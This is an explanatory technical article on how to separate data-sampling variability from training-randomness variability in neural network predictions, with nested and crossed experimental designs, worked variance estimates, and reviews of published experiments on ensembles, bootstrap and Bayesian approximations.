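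Chen and colleagues similarly conclude from their convergence rate that NTK theory may not fully explain why networks perform so well. At that rate, halving the error on MNIST's handwritten digits, which have 784 pixels each, would take about $10^{79}$ times as much data. This overstates the data needed because the images do not fill all 784 dimensions, but real networks plainly learn much faster.

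#### Randomness in the kernel

At finite width, the kernel also depends on the starting weights. In the one-point example, the ratio $K(x,x_1)/K(x_1,x_1)$ might be 0.45 for one seed and 0.55 for another. Even if both starting functions were zero, the two networks would predict 0.225 and 0.275 when the outcome is 0.5, and 2.25 and 2.75 when it is 5. The difference between seeds therefore depends on the outcome, so noise in the outcomes can interact with the seed.

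Kobayashi and colleagues separated the variance due to the starting function from the variance due to the kernel. As the network gets wider, the first approaches a constant, while the second falls in proportion to one over the width. They confirmed this in ensembles of 100 linearised networks trained on small sets of images, where kernel randomness still contributed noticeably at fairly large widths. They also showed that kernel randomness still contributes under ordinary non-linear training in networks with one hidden layer, assuming that the kernel changes very little during training. Experiments support that assumption, but no one had proved it.

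The PNC predictor doesn't remove this kind of randomness. The base and auxiliary networks share a kernel as well as a starting function, so subtracting one from the other leaves $a(x)\,y$, where $a(x)$ still depends on the seed. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address finite-width error, and describe their method as uncertainty quantification for linearised networks. To stay close to the linearised regime, they used 32 hidden neurons per training example, or 32,768 for the largest dataset, and avoided training for too long.

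Subtracting the starting function can also lower accuracy outside the linear regime. Kobayashi and colleagues trained ensembles of small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. In linearised networks trained on 1,000 images, the subtraction changed the ensemble's accuracy from 36.4% to 37.2%. With ordinary training on the full dataset, it lowered accuracy from 62.7% to 57.0%. This is a reason to test such corrections on the particular network before relying on them, although the experiment did not test the PNC predictor itself.

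#### Networks that learn features

In the NTK regime, a network's hidden-layer responses to an input hardly change during training, so the network learns almost no new features. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls this the lazy regime and contrasts it with a rich regime, in which even infinitely wide networks learn features. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) partly disagrees, arguing that one can define features in the lazy regime that do evolve, because the tiny changes in infinitely many neurons add up.

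The two regimes scale the network's output differently, and this determines whether seed noise remains at infinite width. The untrained output is a sum of random contributions from the neurons in the last hidden layer. If there are 10,000 neurons and each contribution has a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of 100. The NTK regime divides this sum by the square root of the width, which gives a starting function with a standard deviation of 1, while the feature-learning regime divides it by the width, which gives 0.01. The starting function is the only source of procedural error in the NTK formula, and in a feature-learning network it disappears as the width grows.

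According to *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025), predictions in the feature-learning regime fluctuate around their infinite-width limit by an amount proportional to one over the square root of the width. Quadrupling the width would then halve the standard deviation across initialisations. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) also describes predictions that do not vary with initialisation in the limit, but this result assumes that the number of training steps and the batch size stay fixed as the width grows. According to the paper, the result is too optimistic when the total amount of data is large compared with the model.

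In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) solved a model of a finite-width network in the lazy regime. Such a network can use only a random selection of the features available to an infinitely wide one. Early in training, this raises the error by an amount inversely proportional to the width. As training continues, the effects of finite width and finite data build up, and the dependence on width comes to vary with the task. Averaging many such networks removes the variation caused by their different random selections, but each network still lacks some features. For the same compute, a wider network therefore improved predictions more than an ensemble did. In this model, the seed-averaged prediction of a narrow network differs from the prediction of a very wide one, and an interval centred on the first can miss the second.

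## How can the two sources be told apart in practice?

The most direct way to separate the two sources is to train several networks on each of several datasets. The spread in predictions among networks trained on the same dataset measures procedural variability. The spread between the dataset averages measures data variability, once the analyst subtracts the part due to seed noise remaining in those averages.

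### The nested experiment

1. Choose the training recipe, the size of the training sets and the cases to predict, and keep them the same throughout.
2. Obtain $A$ training sets.
3. Train $B$ networks on each training set, using a new seed for every run, and save all the predictions.
4. For each case, calculate the mean and the variance of the $B$ predictions within each dataset.
5. Average these variances over the datasets. The result estimates procedural variability.
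6. Calculate the variance of the $A$ dataset means and subtract the result of step 5 divided by $B$. The difference estimates data variability.

Statisticians call this design nested because each seed is used with only one dataset. For each network width, Neal and colleagues trained 100 networks, using ten datasets and ten seeds per dataset.

Let $f_{ij}$ be the prediction of run $j$ on dataset $i$, $\bar f_i$ the mean for dataset $i$ and $\bar f$ the overall mean. The two estimates are

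$$S_W^2=\frac{1}{A(B-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{A}\sum_{j=1}^{B}(f_{ij}-\bar f_i)^2,\qquad \hat V_D=\underbrace{\frac{1}{A-1}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(\bar f_i-\bar f)^2}_{\text{variance of the dataset means}}-\frac{S_W^2}{B}.$$

$S_W^2$ estimates the training term of the usual formula, $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$, and $\hat V_D$ estimates the data term. Here is a small example with three datasets and two seeds each:

| | First run | Second run | Mean | Variance within the dataset |
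|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.0050 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.0018 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.0032 |

The within-dataset variance is the average of the last column, 0.0033. The three means have a variance of 0.0063. Subtracting half the within-dataset variance, 0.0017, gives a corrected data variance of 0.0046, so the uncorrected 0.0063 is 36% too high.

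The correction is necessary because averaging $B$ runs leaves $1/B$ of the procedural variance in each dataset mean. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) proves that the uncorrected estimate of the data variance is too high by exactly this amount on average. The error may not be negligible even with many seeds. If the procedural variance is four times the data variance, an uncorrected estimate with ten seeds per dataset is 40% too high.

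Runs sometimes crash, which leaves some datasets with fewer predictions than others. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, gives a version of the estimate by Sun and colleagues that allows for this. With $n_i$ runs on dataset $i$ and $C$ runs in total, it is

$$\hat V_D=\frac{\sum_i n_i(\bar f_i-\bar f)^2-(A-1)\,S_W^2}{C-\sum_i n_i^2/C},$$

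where $\bar f$ is now the average of all $C$ predictions and $S_W^2$ is the sum of the squared deviations within datasets divided by $C-A$. If the second run on dataset 3 had crashed, the estimate would be 0.0066.

### Imprecise and negative estimates

The change from 0.0046 to 0.0066 after losing one run shows how little six runs can establish. In the full example, the data account for 58% of the estimated total variance, but if the predictions are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for this share runs from 0 to 99%. The dataset means would be at least this far apart about 15% of the time even if the data had no effect.

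The estimated data variance can also be negative. Suppose the predictions are (0.60, 0.70), (0.62, 0.66) and (0.70, 0.62). The dataset means are 0.65, 0.64 and 0.66, with a variance of 0.0001. The within-dataset variance is 0.0030, so the corrected estimate is 0.0001 − 0.0030/2 = −0.0014. TIBCO's *Example 4*, from the manual of a statistics program, attributes such a result to greater variation within groups than between them. Here, the dataset means are closer together than seed noise alone would usually make them.

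The estimate of the variance due to data sampling is the difference between two uncertain numbers, so it can be negative even though a true variance cannot. With three datasets and two seeds, it would be negative about 26% of the time even if the two sources contributed equally. A negative estimate therefore shows that the experiment was too small to measure the effect of the data, not that the data have no effect.

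Many analysts replace a negative estimate of the data variance with zero. This is reasonable for a single patient, but it biases an average over many patients. If the true data variance were zero for every patient, the positive errors would remain and the negative ones would become zero. With three datasets and two seeds, the average estimate would then be 23% of the procedural variance. It is better to average the original estimates first and replace only the final result with zero if it is negative.

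Averaging over patients also makes the estimate more precise, but a thousand patients don't provide a thousand independent estimates, because all of the estimates depend on the same few datasets. One unusual dataset may shift many predictions together. A bootstrap of the variance estimates should therefore resample whole datasets, each with all of its runs.

### Using the same seeds on every dataset

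In a crossed design, the analyst trains with the same $B$ seeds on every dataset. Each seed then has its own average over datasets, so the analyst can estimate the seed's main effect separately from its interaction with the dataset. This separation is meaningful only for random choices that represent the same thing on every dataset, such as the initial weights.

The calculation starts from what remains of each prediction after removing both main effects:

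$$e_{ij}=f_{ij}-\bar f_{i\cdot}-\bar f_{\cdot j}+\bar f,\qquad S_e^2=\frac{\sum_{ij}e_{ij}^2}{(A-1)(B-1)},$$

where $\bar f_{i\cdot}$ is the mean for a dataset and $\bar f_{\cdot j}$ is the mean for a seed. $S_e^2$ estimates the interaction. The variance of the dataset means minus $S_e^2/B$ estimates $V_D$, and the variance of the seed means minus $S_e^2/A$ estimates $V_\gamma$.

Suppose the two columns of the example came from the same two seeds. Their means are 0.607 and 0.633, and the estimates are 0.0041 for $V_D$, 0.0045 for $V_{D\gamma}$ and −0.0011 for $V_\gamma$. The last two add up to 0.0033 before rounding, which is the same procedural variance as in the earlier calculation, but the data variance is now 0.0041 instead of 0.0046.

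The two designs need different corrections because a shared seed shifts all the dataset means by the same amount, which doesn't change the variance between them. Only the interaction adds noise to that variance. An analyst who reuses seeds 1 to $B$ on every dataset but applies the nested formula therefore subtracts too much, by $V_\gamma/B$ on average. (In the example the difference goes the other way, because the estimate of $V_\gamma$ happens to be negative.)

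With two runs per dataset, there is a simpler estimate that works for both designs. Goda's recommended version is the covariance between the first and second runs:

$$\hat V_D=\frac{1}{A-1}\sum_{i=1}^{A}(f_{i1}-\bar f_{\cdot1})(f_{i2}-\bar f_{\cdot2}).$$

The two runs on a dataset share the effect of the data but have separate seed noise. This noise averages out in their product, so it doesn't need to be subtracted. In the example, this again gives 0.0041.

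This estimate can be very noisy when the data cause only a small share of the variance. For shares below about 10%, Zhang and Chen point to a four-run method by Owen. For networks, this means training on datasets A and B with one seed and on A and C with another, then multiplying the difference between the first two predictions by the difference between the second two. Each seed's main effect cancels in the subtraction, which helps when those effects are large. It doesn't help when the only training randomness is a single shuffle of the records, because the shuffle has no main effect.

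#### Noise within a single combination

A crossed grid with one run per combination can't separate the interaction from hardware noise, because $S_e^2$ includes both. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) fine-tuned an AI agent that operates websites, using the same eight seeds on each of three independent batches of data. They found that the seed's main effect was small and attributed the residual variation to differences between otherwise identical runs. But they trained only once per combination, so the residual also includes any interaction between batch and seed. Some of it was probably run-to-run noise, because retraining the same configuration changed the share of correct clicks from 5% to 86%.

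Separating interaction from noise requires repeating runs with everything held fixed. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this for evaluation noise in agents trained to move through grid-world maps. It crosses 30 training seeds with test maps and evaluates the same weights on the same map more than once, so it can estimate the seed, map, interaction and noise components separately. For a grid of datasets and seeds, the equivalent is to repeat some complete training runs with the same dataset and seed. If the repeated runs give identical predictions, as they should on deterministic hardware, the whole residual is interaction.

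*Memory or a Clock?* also tests its software on artificial data with known variance components. This is useful because a wrong correction gives plausible numbers and no error message.

### How many datasets and how many seeds?

An analyst who has enough compute for 60 training runs could use 30 datasets with two seeds each, three datasets with 20 seeds each, or something in between. The table shows the standard error of each variance estimate as a share of the true variance, assuming a nested design, normally distributed variation, and equal data and procedural variances.

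| Datasets | Seeds per dataset | Error in data variance | Error in procedural variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 41% | 26% |
| 20 | 3 | 44% | 22% |
| 12 | 5 | 51% | 20% |
| 6 | 10 | 70% | 19% |
| 3 | 20 | 105% | 19% |

Data variability is harder to estimate than procedural variability because every seed on every dataset provides information about procedural variability, but only a new dataset provides much about data variability. If the total number of training runs is fixed, going from two seeds per dataset to 20 slightly improves the estimate of procedural variability but makes the estimate of data variability much worse, because the runs cover fewer datasets.

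With a large number of runs, the best number of seeds per dataset for estimating data variance is approximately

$$B\approx1+\frac{V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}}{V_D},$$

with a minimum of two. This is two seeds when the sources are equal and five when the procedural variance is four times as large. The formula doesn't contain the total number of runs, so additional compute should go into more datasets. Goda describes the same property of the estimator by Sun and colleagues, whose best number of inner runs stays bounded as the budget grows. Burch and Harris, in *Estimating Intraclass Correlation*, reached similar advice for agricultural and industrial experiments. They looked for the shortest confidence interval for a source's share of the variance, and recommended no more than four observations per group.

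Without the correction, reducing the bias requires more seeds per dataset, and Zhang and Chen show that the best number grows with the cube root of the total number of runs. For 1,000 runs and equal variances, their formula gives 100 datasets with ten seeds each, and the typical error in the estimated data variance is about 19%. The corrected estimate, with 500 datasets and two seeds each, has an error of about 10%.

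The ratio of the variances is usually unknown beforehand, so Zhang and Chen estimate it from a pilot experiment with about a tenth of the runs. But the number of datasets often depends more on how much data there is than on compute.

### Where the new datasets come from

Fresh draws from the population are the standard for judging the alternatives. A simulation can generate them easily and without bias. Real studies need to collect new data, and records from another year or hospital may come from a different population. The estimated data variability will then include the difference between populations.

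Someone with a very large dataset can split it into disjoint parts that are independent of one another. Each part is much smaller than the original, so the results show how predictions vary at the smaller size. Jiménez and colleagues divided 1.2 million New York taxi records into 100 parts of 12,067 and trained five networks on each part. If data variance follows the classical rate, meaning it is inversely proportional to sample size, their experiment overstates the data variance of a network trained on all the records by a factor of 100, and dividing by 100 corrects for this. There is no equally general rule for rescaling the procedural variance. The method is hardly usable for a dataset of 500 patients, since ten parts would contain only 50 patients each.

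Overlapping subsamples keep the datasets larger but make them too similar. If an analyst repeatedly takes 90% of the records without replacement, the variance of a simple average across subsamples is only 11% of the true sampling variance. With 50% of the records the two are equal, though this may not hold for a neural network. On their hardest task, Sahu and Pandey found that the standard deviation of the success rate was 0.18 with subsamples of one batch and 0.36 with independent batches. Success fell below 10% in three of ten runs on independent batches but in none of 24 runs on subsamples.

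The ordinary bootstrap gives the right variance for a simple average, but its datasets can only contain records from the original sample. If a hospital's 500 patients include nobody with a rare condition, no resampled dataset will include such a patient either. The bootstrap therefore understates how much predictions for patients with that condition could change with new data. For networks, the bootstrap also has a bias in the opposite direction, which won't generally cancel the first. Refits that gain little from duplicate records behave as if the dataset were smaller, and predictions usually vary more with less data.

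Dirichlet reweighting keeps every record but changes how much each one counts. The analyst draws a positive number for each record from an exponential distribution, then scales the numbers to average one. One patient might count 0.2 times and another 1.9 times. Jain and Bates prove that their large-sample result holds for both Dirichlet weights and the ordinary bootstrap. They hypothesize that Dirichlet weights are preferable in deep learning, but they didn't test this.

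This hypothesis may not hold for networks that fit their training data exactly. If the loss on every record is zero, the weighted total is also zero, whatever weights the records have. Reweighting the records therefore doesn't change which solutions are best, although it may change the path that training takes. In the wide-network theory, for example, a single training point with outcome 0.5 gave a seed-averaged prediction of 0.25 at a nearby input. Without regularisation, the prediction would still be 0.25 if the point counted 0.2 times or 1.9 times. Dirichlet reweighting can therefore greatly understate data variability for these networks. The ordinary bootstrap is less affected because it leaves out some records entirely, so the network no longer has to fit them.

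### What cheaper methods capture

Few people train dozens of networks to get one set of predictions. Methods that train fewer networks measure parts of the variance, and what changes between runs determines which parts. The example column assumes that $V_D=0.010$, $V_\gamma=0.002$ and $V_{D\gamma}=0.008$, and that the bootstrap imitates new data perfectly.

| Method | What its spread estimates | Example | What it leaves out |
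|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ | 0.010 | $V_D$ |
| Bootstrap with one fixed seed | $V_D+V_{D\gamma}$ | 0.018 | $V_\gamma$ |
| Bootstrap with fresh seeds | $V_D+V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ | 0.020 | Nothing, but it gives only the total |
| Bootstrap of five-member ensembles, between ensembles | $V_D+(V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma})/5$ | 0.012 | Most of $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ |
| The same, within ensembles | $V_\gamma+V_{D\gamma}$ | 0.010 | $V_D$ |

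The entries for the deep ensemble and the fixed seed are averages over possible datasets and seeds, so the result for a particular dataset or seed may differ.

Fixing the seed in a bootstrap leaves the interaction between data and seed in the measured variance, so it does not isolate data variability. In the example, the variance measured this way is 80% higher than $V_D$ and almost as large as the total. If batch order is the only source of training randomness and its main effect is zero, fixing the seed does not change the variance on average.

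The bootstrap of ensembles is the nested experiment with resampled datasets. Subtracting a fifth of the within-ensemble variance from 0.012 gives the correct $V_D$ of 0.010. Another option, which takes less compute, is to run a bootstrap with fresh seeds and one ordinary deep ensemble, then subtract the ensemble's variance from the bootstrap's. In the example this gives 0.020 − 0.010 = 0.010. This method takes 30 runs with 20 refits and a ten-member ensemble. It assumes that procedural variability is typical on the ensemble's one dataset, and the result may again be negative.

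Jain and Bates tested how well an ensemble measures procedural variability. For three of their four classification tasks, they trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets and ten more on the original data. For the fourth, ImageNet, which has 1.28 million photographs, they used four of each. An ensemble trained on one dataset was a good guide to procedural variability. Its uncertainty was 83 to 94% as large as the procedural variability measured in the full experiment, and the two measures ranked the test cases similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

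Jain and Bates's estimate of the data part needs more caution. They replaced the exact averages in their entropy formula with averages over these small ensembles, which leaves seed noise in the data part, as it does for the variance. With four seeds, this adds about a quarter of the training part to the data part. The error overstates the effect of the data, so it biases the result against their conclusion that training randomness dominates. If Dirichlet weights understate the effect of the data, that would bias the result towards this conclusion.

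### Dropout, Laplace and influence functions

Three other methods need only one trained network and don't retrain it on new data or with a new seed. Their results don't correspond neatly to any combination of $V_D$, $V_\gamma$ and $V_{D\gamma}$.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout switched on after training and makes many predictions for the same case, each with a different random subset of neurons. Suppose dropout acts on the last hidden layer, where neuron $i$ contributes $c_i$ to the prediction, and switches each neuron off with probability $p$. The remaining contributions are scaled up by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average unchanged, so the variance is

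$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2.$$

If 100 neurons contribute 0.004 each to a prediction of 0.40, the standard deviation is 0.02 at a dropout rate of $p=0.2$ and 0.04 at $p=0.5$, so a researcher can double the reported uncertainty by changing the dropout rate. The formula includes neither the number of training records nor the spread between seeds, although both can affect the result indirectly through the contributions $c_i$.

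The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve to the plausible weights around a single minimum. It uses the curvature of the loss there, plus a constant $\alpha$ that sets how strongly the prior favors weights near zero. In steep directions the result resembles the delta method and, like it, leaves out other minima that another training run might reach. In flat directions the analyst's choice of $\alpha$ determines the result, as in the pacemaker example.

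Influence functions estimate how the weights would change if a training record counted a little more or less. Jain and Bates used them to approximate the results of retraining on 100 reweighted datasets. They trained a single small network on MNIST and applied the approximation to its last two layers. The resulting uncertainties were correlated with those from Monte Carlo dropout but about a tenth as large. Jain and Bates suspect that the estimates were so small because training randomness can't be measured from one trained network. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because dropout doesn't measure the true variance either.

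### A test against a reference grid

Jiménez and colleagues compared such methods with a full experiment in a 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They generated data from a known curve that changes rapidly on the left and has noisy outcomes on the right. For each training set size (50, 100 and 500 examples), they built the reference grid from 20 freshly drawn datasets and ten initialisations. On the taxi data, the reference was the grid of 100 disjoint parts and five seeds, and the methods under test also trained on 1% of the records.

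They also tested variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, two ways to approximate a Bayesian distribution over weights; a Gaussian process, which is a kernel method; and evidential regression, in which one network learns to output its own uncertainty. The table gives the average epistemic variance over the test cases.

| Method | Simulated, 100 examples | Simulated, 500 examples | Taxi trips |
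|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, both sources | 0.041 | 0.013 | 0.0129 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.0083 |
| Bootstrap | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.0082 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.0106 |
| Evidential regression | 0.003 | 0.013 | not tested |
| Variational inference | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.0055 |
| Gaussian process | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.0636 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.211 | 0.487 | 0.0137 |
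| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 2.131 | 0.378 | 0.1148 |

Jiménez and colleagues conclude that the ten-member deep ensemble captured only procedural variability. The taxi results support this well, since the ensemble's estimate of 0.0083 is 86% of the procedural part of the reference variance (0.0096) but only 64% of the total. In the simulation, the ensemble seems to have missed part of the procedural variability too. Procedural variance exceeded data variance at almost every test point, so with 100 examples the procedural variance was probably above 0.02 on average, about three times the ensemble's estimate. This may be because the reference networks trained for 500 epochs, while the ensembles trained for 50, 250 or 500.

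The bootstrap and the deep ensemble gave nearly identical values, although the bootstrap's should have been higher because its members differed in data as well as seeds. Each member used a bootstrap sample of 60% of the records, and the effect of this depends on whether they were drawn with replacement. For a simple average, drawing 60% without replacement gives two thirds of the correct variance, while drawing the same number with replacement gives five thirds. Neither way of sampling explains why resampling added nothing measurable. In the simulation, the standard deviation of the estimates was also often larger than the estimate itself.

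Monte Carlo dropout behaved as expected from its formula. When the training set grew from 100 to 500 examples, the reference variance fell by about two thirds, but the dropout variance fell only from 0.009 to 0.008.

The averages reported by Jiménez and colleagues show that some methods gave estimates above the reference, although they write that all the methods were systematically below it. With 100 examples, the Laplace approximation's variance was about 100 times the reference, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo's was about 50 times. They acknowledge that some Bayesian methods gave higher values with little data, and attribute this to the methods' failure to learn the underlying curve. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also overestimated the outcome noise roughly tenfold, so these runs are weak evidence about what a well-tuned Bayesian method would do.

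The advice to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds is therefore safe for some methods but not for others. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that no method reproduced the reference variance in all three settings and that some estimates were too high and others too low.

The reference may need a correction. For taxi trips, subtracting the procedural variance of 0.0096 from the total of 0.0129 leaves 0.0033 for the data, but Jiménez and colleagues don't describe removing the seed noise that remains in the dataset means. With five seeds per dataset, that noise would be $0.0096/5=0.0019$, so the actual data variance may be only about 0.0014. With unbiased estimates, using more seeds would shrink the uncorrected data part and only make the procedural part more precise, although they suggest that the procedural part would shrink.

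### Are ensemble members samples from a posterior?

Some researchers defend the deep ensemble with a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data is seen, and updates it to a posterior. The posterior describes which weights are plausible given the one dataset at hand, so the analysis doesn't need to consider other datasets. Wilson and Izmailov argued in 2020 that ensemble members from different valleys can serve as samples from an approximate posterior. If so, their spread would already represent the uncertainty due to limited data, and no data term would be missing.

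A posterior can measure data variability without new datasets because, under standard conditions, its variance and the sampling variance become equal as the dataset grows. Jain and Bates illustrate this with a logistic regression on one input. They drew 100 samples from the exact posterior and fitted the model to 100 bootstrap datasets, and the two sets of curves looked almost the same.

But training with different seeds doesn't generally produce samples from that posterior. In the earlier example with the heights of 49 people, the standard error of the average is 1 cm, and with a very weak prior the posterior standard deviation is also 1 cm. If we train an ensemble of a hundred models that each find the average by minimising the squared error exactly, they all give the same answer, so the ensemble's spread is zero. The logistic regression would have the same problem, because its loss has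 only one minimum.

For networks with many valleys, the spread isn't zero, but the algorithm determines how often training reaches each valley. In a posterior, a valley's probability depends on the prior and on how well its weights fit the data. Nothing in ordinary training makes these frequencies match the posterior probabilities. Ensembles can cover several valleys, while the Laplace approximation and many forms of variational inference usually describe only one. An ensemble may therefore be the better approximation when most of the posterior uncertainty is about which valley is right.

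Jain and Bates offer a more careful defence of deep ensembles. They prove that the bootstrap's mutual information matches the Bayesian value in large samples, then divide the bootstrap value into a part due to data sampling and a part due to training randomness. In their experiments, the training part is larger, and the deep ensemble captures most of it. They infer that deep ensembles work well because these ensembles capture most of an estimate that is correct in large samples.

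This argument is weak because its first and last steps need different conditions. The theorem assumes that the model can represent the truth, that the data identify a single set of weights, and that each fit finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. If all three hold, every seed gives the same answer and the training part is zero, so a deep ensemble would capture none of the uncertainty. If the training part is large, the assumptions have failed, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the bootstrap total matches the Bayesian value. Jain and Bates acknowledge that correct specification and identifiability are doubtful for deep networks, and that standard Bayesian formulations can't account for training randomness. Their experiments are still good evidence of what an ensemble measures, but they don't show that it approximates a posterior.

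In simple models, also varying the data can turn an ensemble into a posterior sampler. Suppose we add new random noise, with a standard deviation of 7 cm, to each of the 49 heights before each of the hundred models calculates the average. The noise shifts each model's average by a different amount, with a standard deviation of $7/\sqrt{49}=1$ cm, which is exactly the posterior spread. This form of bootstrap supplies the data variability that changing the seed alone leaves out.

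## Which source is larger?

Published experiments differ on which source is larger. In several image and text classifiers, retraining with a new seed changed predictions more than changing the data did. In small chemistry models and in wide, shallow networks, changing the data had the larger effect. Some of this difference is real, and some arises because the experiments measured different quantities.

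### Wide and narrow networks

Neal and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer on photographs of objects and of house numbers. For each width, they made ten bootstrap datasets and trained ten networks on each, using different random seeds. They kept training long after most networks had fitted the training data perfectly, and used no dropout or data augmentation.

Procedural variability was substantial in narrow networks. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data, it fell steadily as width increased. Data variability rose slowly with width and then levelled off. The predictions of wide networks therefore varied less overall, and most of the remaining variation came from data sampling.

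Total variance also fell as width increased when there were only 100 training examples, and when the optimiser used the full dataset at every step and so had no batch order. Adding layers gave a different trend. The theory of very wide networks shows that total variance need not fall to zero as width grows.

### Image and text classifiers

Jain and Bates reached the opposite conclusion with larger models. They compared the two parts of the mutual information for every test case and fitted a straight line through the origin. The line's slope gives the typical size of the data part relative to the training part.

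| Task | Training examples | Model | Data part ÷ training part | After removing seed noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50,000 | Trained from scratch | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 1.28 million | Trained from scratch | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | New layers on a pretrained network | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| News topics | 120,000 | Pretrained language model, fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.32 |

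The last column roughly corrects for the seed noise left in the dataset averages by subtracting 0.25 for ImageNet and 0.10 for the other tasks. Training randomness was the larger source in all four tasks, with or without the correction.

Jain and Bates infer that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data, but this holds only for small ensembles. By the corrected ratios, data sampling becomes the larger source of variation once the ensemble has three networks for skin lesions, four for news, five for ImageNet and ten for CIFAR-10.

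The influence-function estimates are about a tenth as large as those from Monte Carlo dropout, but this comparison adds little evidence about which source is larger, because dropout doesn't measure training randomness.

### Small chemistry datasets

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, studied nine datasets with 304 to 4,658 training examples. Most of the tasks were to predict a property of a molecule, such as whether it damages the liver. They trained a small network ten times, each time on a different bootstrap sample of the same training set, and compared all 45 pairs of runs. Two runs differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they disagreed on the class of 8.0 to 21.8% of the test cases.

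The researchers then compared two ways of averaging five networks. In a deep ensemble, all five train on the same bootstrap sample and differ only in their seeds. In bagging, each network has its own bootstrap sample and its own seed. The table shows the churn between two retrainings with each method on five of the datasets.

| Dataset | Training examples | One network | Deep ensemble of 5 | Bagging of 5 |
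|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver injury | 304 | 16.8% | 17.0% | 8.4% |
| Inhibition of the enzyme BACE | 968 | 16.1% | 15.8% | 9.7% |
| Heat stability of porous crystals | 1,251 | 21.8% | 17.2% | 11.3% |
| Passage into the brain | 1,300 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Mutagenicity | 4,658 | 15.2% | 14.6% | 8.0% |

Bagging cut churn by 40 to 54% across the nine datasets. Deep ensembles made a clear difference only for the porous crystals, and on the other datasets they changed churn by less than one percentage point in either direction.

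#### What the design can separate

In every retraining, Prastalo and Jablonka changed the initialisation as well as the bootstrap sample. The churn of a single network, 8.0 to 21.8%, therefore includes data variability, procedural variability and their interaction, although they describe churn as the part of the variation that comes from sampling the data. These figures can't be used to tell which source is larger.

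Training randomness was probably a minor source of variation on most of these datasets, judging by indirect evidence from the deep ensembles. Averaging five seeds removes four fifths of the variance due to training. If training accounted for 80% of the total variance, as the corrected ratio for ImageNet implies, an ensemble of five would cut the total by 64%. Churn would then fall by about 40%, assuming it is roughly proportional to the standard deviation, but the actual falls were far smaller.

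A second measure in the same experiment allows a rough estimate of the procedural share. This measure is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted probabilities of two retrainings, which is approximately proportional to the variance when the predictions differ only a little. Deep ensembles reduced the divergence by 5 to 13% on seven datasets, 23% for mutagenicity and 45% for the porous crystals. Dividing these reductions by 0.8 gives a procedural share of about 6 to 16% for the seven datasets, 29% for mutagenicity and 56% for the crystals. These shares may be too high, because averaging also makes extreme probabilities more moderate, which in itself lowers the divergence.

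Comparing the members of one deep ensemble would be a more direct measurement, since they are trained on the same data and differ only in training randomness.

#### Why bagging had an advantage

The comparison between bagging and deep ensembles favours bagging for a reason unrelated to new data. Both bagged models in a pair use bootstrap samples from the same original training set. As the number of samples grows, both models approach the same average, and the churn between them goes to zero. All members of a deep ensemble train on one bootstrap sample, so adding members can't remove the effect of that sample.

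Estimating a town's average height from a sample of 49 people illustrates the difference. The mean of one bootstrap sample varies around the original sample's mean with a standard deviation of about 1 cm. Averaging the means of five bootstrap samples reduces this to 0.45 cm. But resampling doesn't reduce the original sample mean's standard error of 1 cm as an estimate of the town's average.

Averaging five independent draws lowers the standard deviation by 55% compared with a single draw, and averaging two lowers it by 29%. Prastalo and Jablonka measured churn, the difference between two predictions, on three regression datasets. Bagging cut churn by 55 to 58% with five networks and by 29 to 32% with two. The close match suggests that bagging mostly averaged out the randomness of the bootstrap. It is still unknown how much bagging would stabilise predictions if a laboratory collected an entirely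 new dataset.

Churn can also fall when all the networks in a model train on the same data. Prastalo and Jablonka trained pairs of networks together with a penalty for disagreeing, then averaged their predictions. Churn fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points over 11 datasets when the two networks had different bootstrap samples, and by 5.3 points when they shared one. The penalty evidently makes predictions less sensitive to the data even without different samples. However, accuracy on the porous crystals dropped by more than five points in both versions.

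### A crossed experiment with computer-using agents

Sahu and Pandey crossed three independent batches of training data with eight seeds, using a 35-billion-parameter model that operates websites from screenshots. In each of three tasks, they trained it to correct one mistake and scored it by the share of test screens on which it took the right action. The table gives shares of the variance, calculated from their estimated standard deviations.

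| Correct action | Average score | Data | Seed | Residual | Test screens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after placing an order | 0.79 | 16% | 8% | 53% | 23% |
| Click the right field in a form | 0.72 | 21% | 9% | 35% | 35% |
| Click a search filter | 0.29 | 48% | 10% | 34% | 7% |

The seed explained at most 10% of the variance, and the data explained most on the hardest task. But the seed column contains only the seed's main effect. The usual formula also counts the residual, which mixes hardware noise with any interaction between seed and data, as procedural variability.

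The seed and residual columns add up to about 60%, 44% and 45% of the variance on the three tasks, so procedural variability was larger than data variability on the first two and about equal to it on the third. A small main effect of the seed would also make sense if the seed mostly determined the order of the examples.

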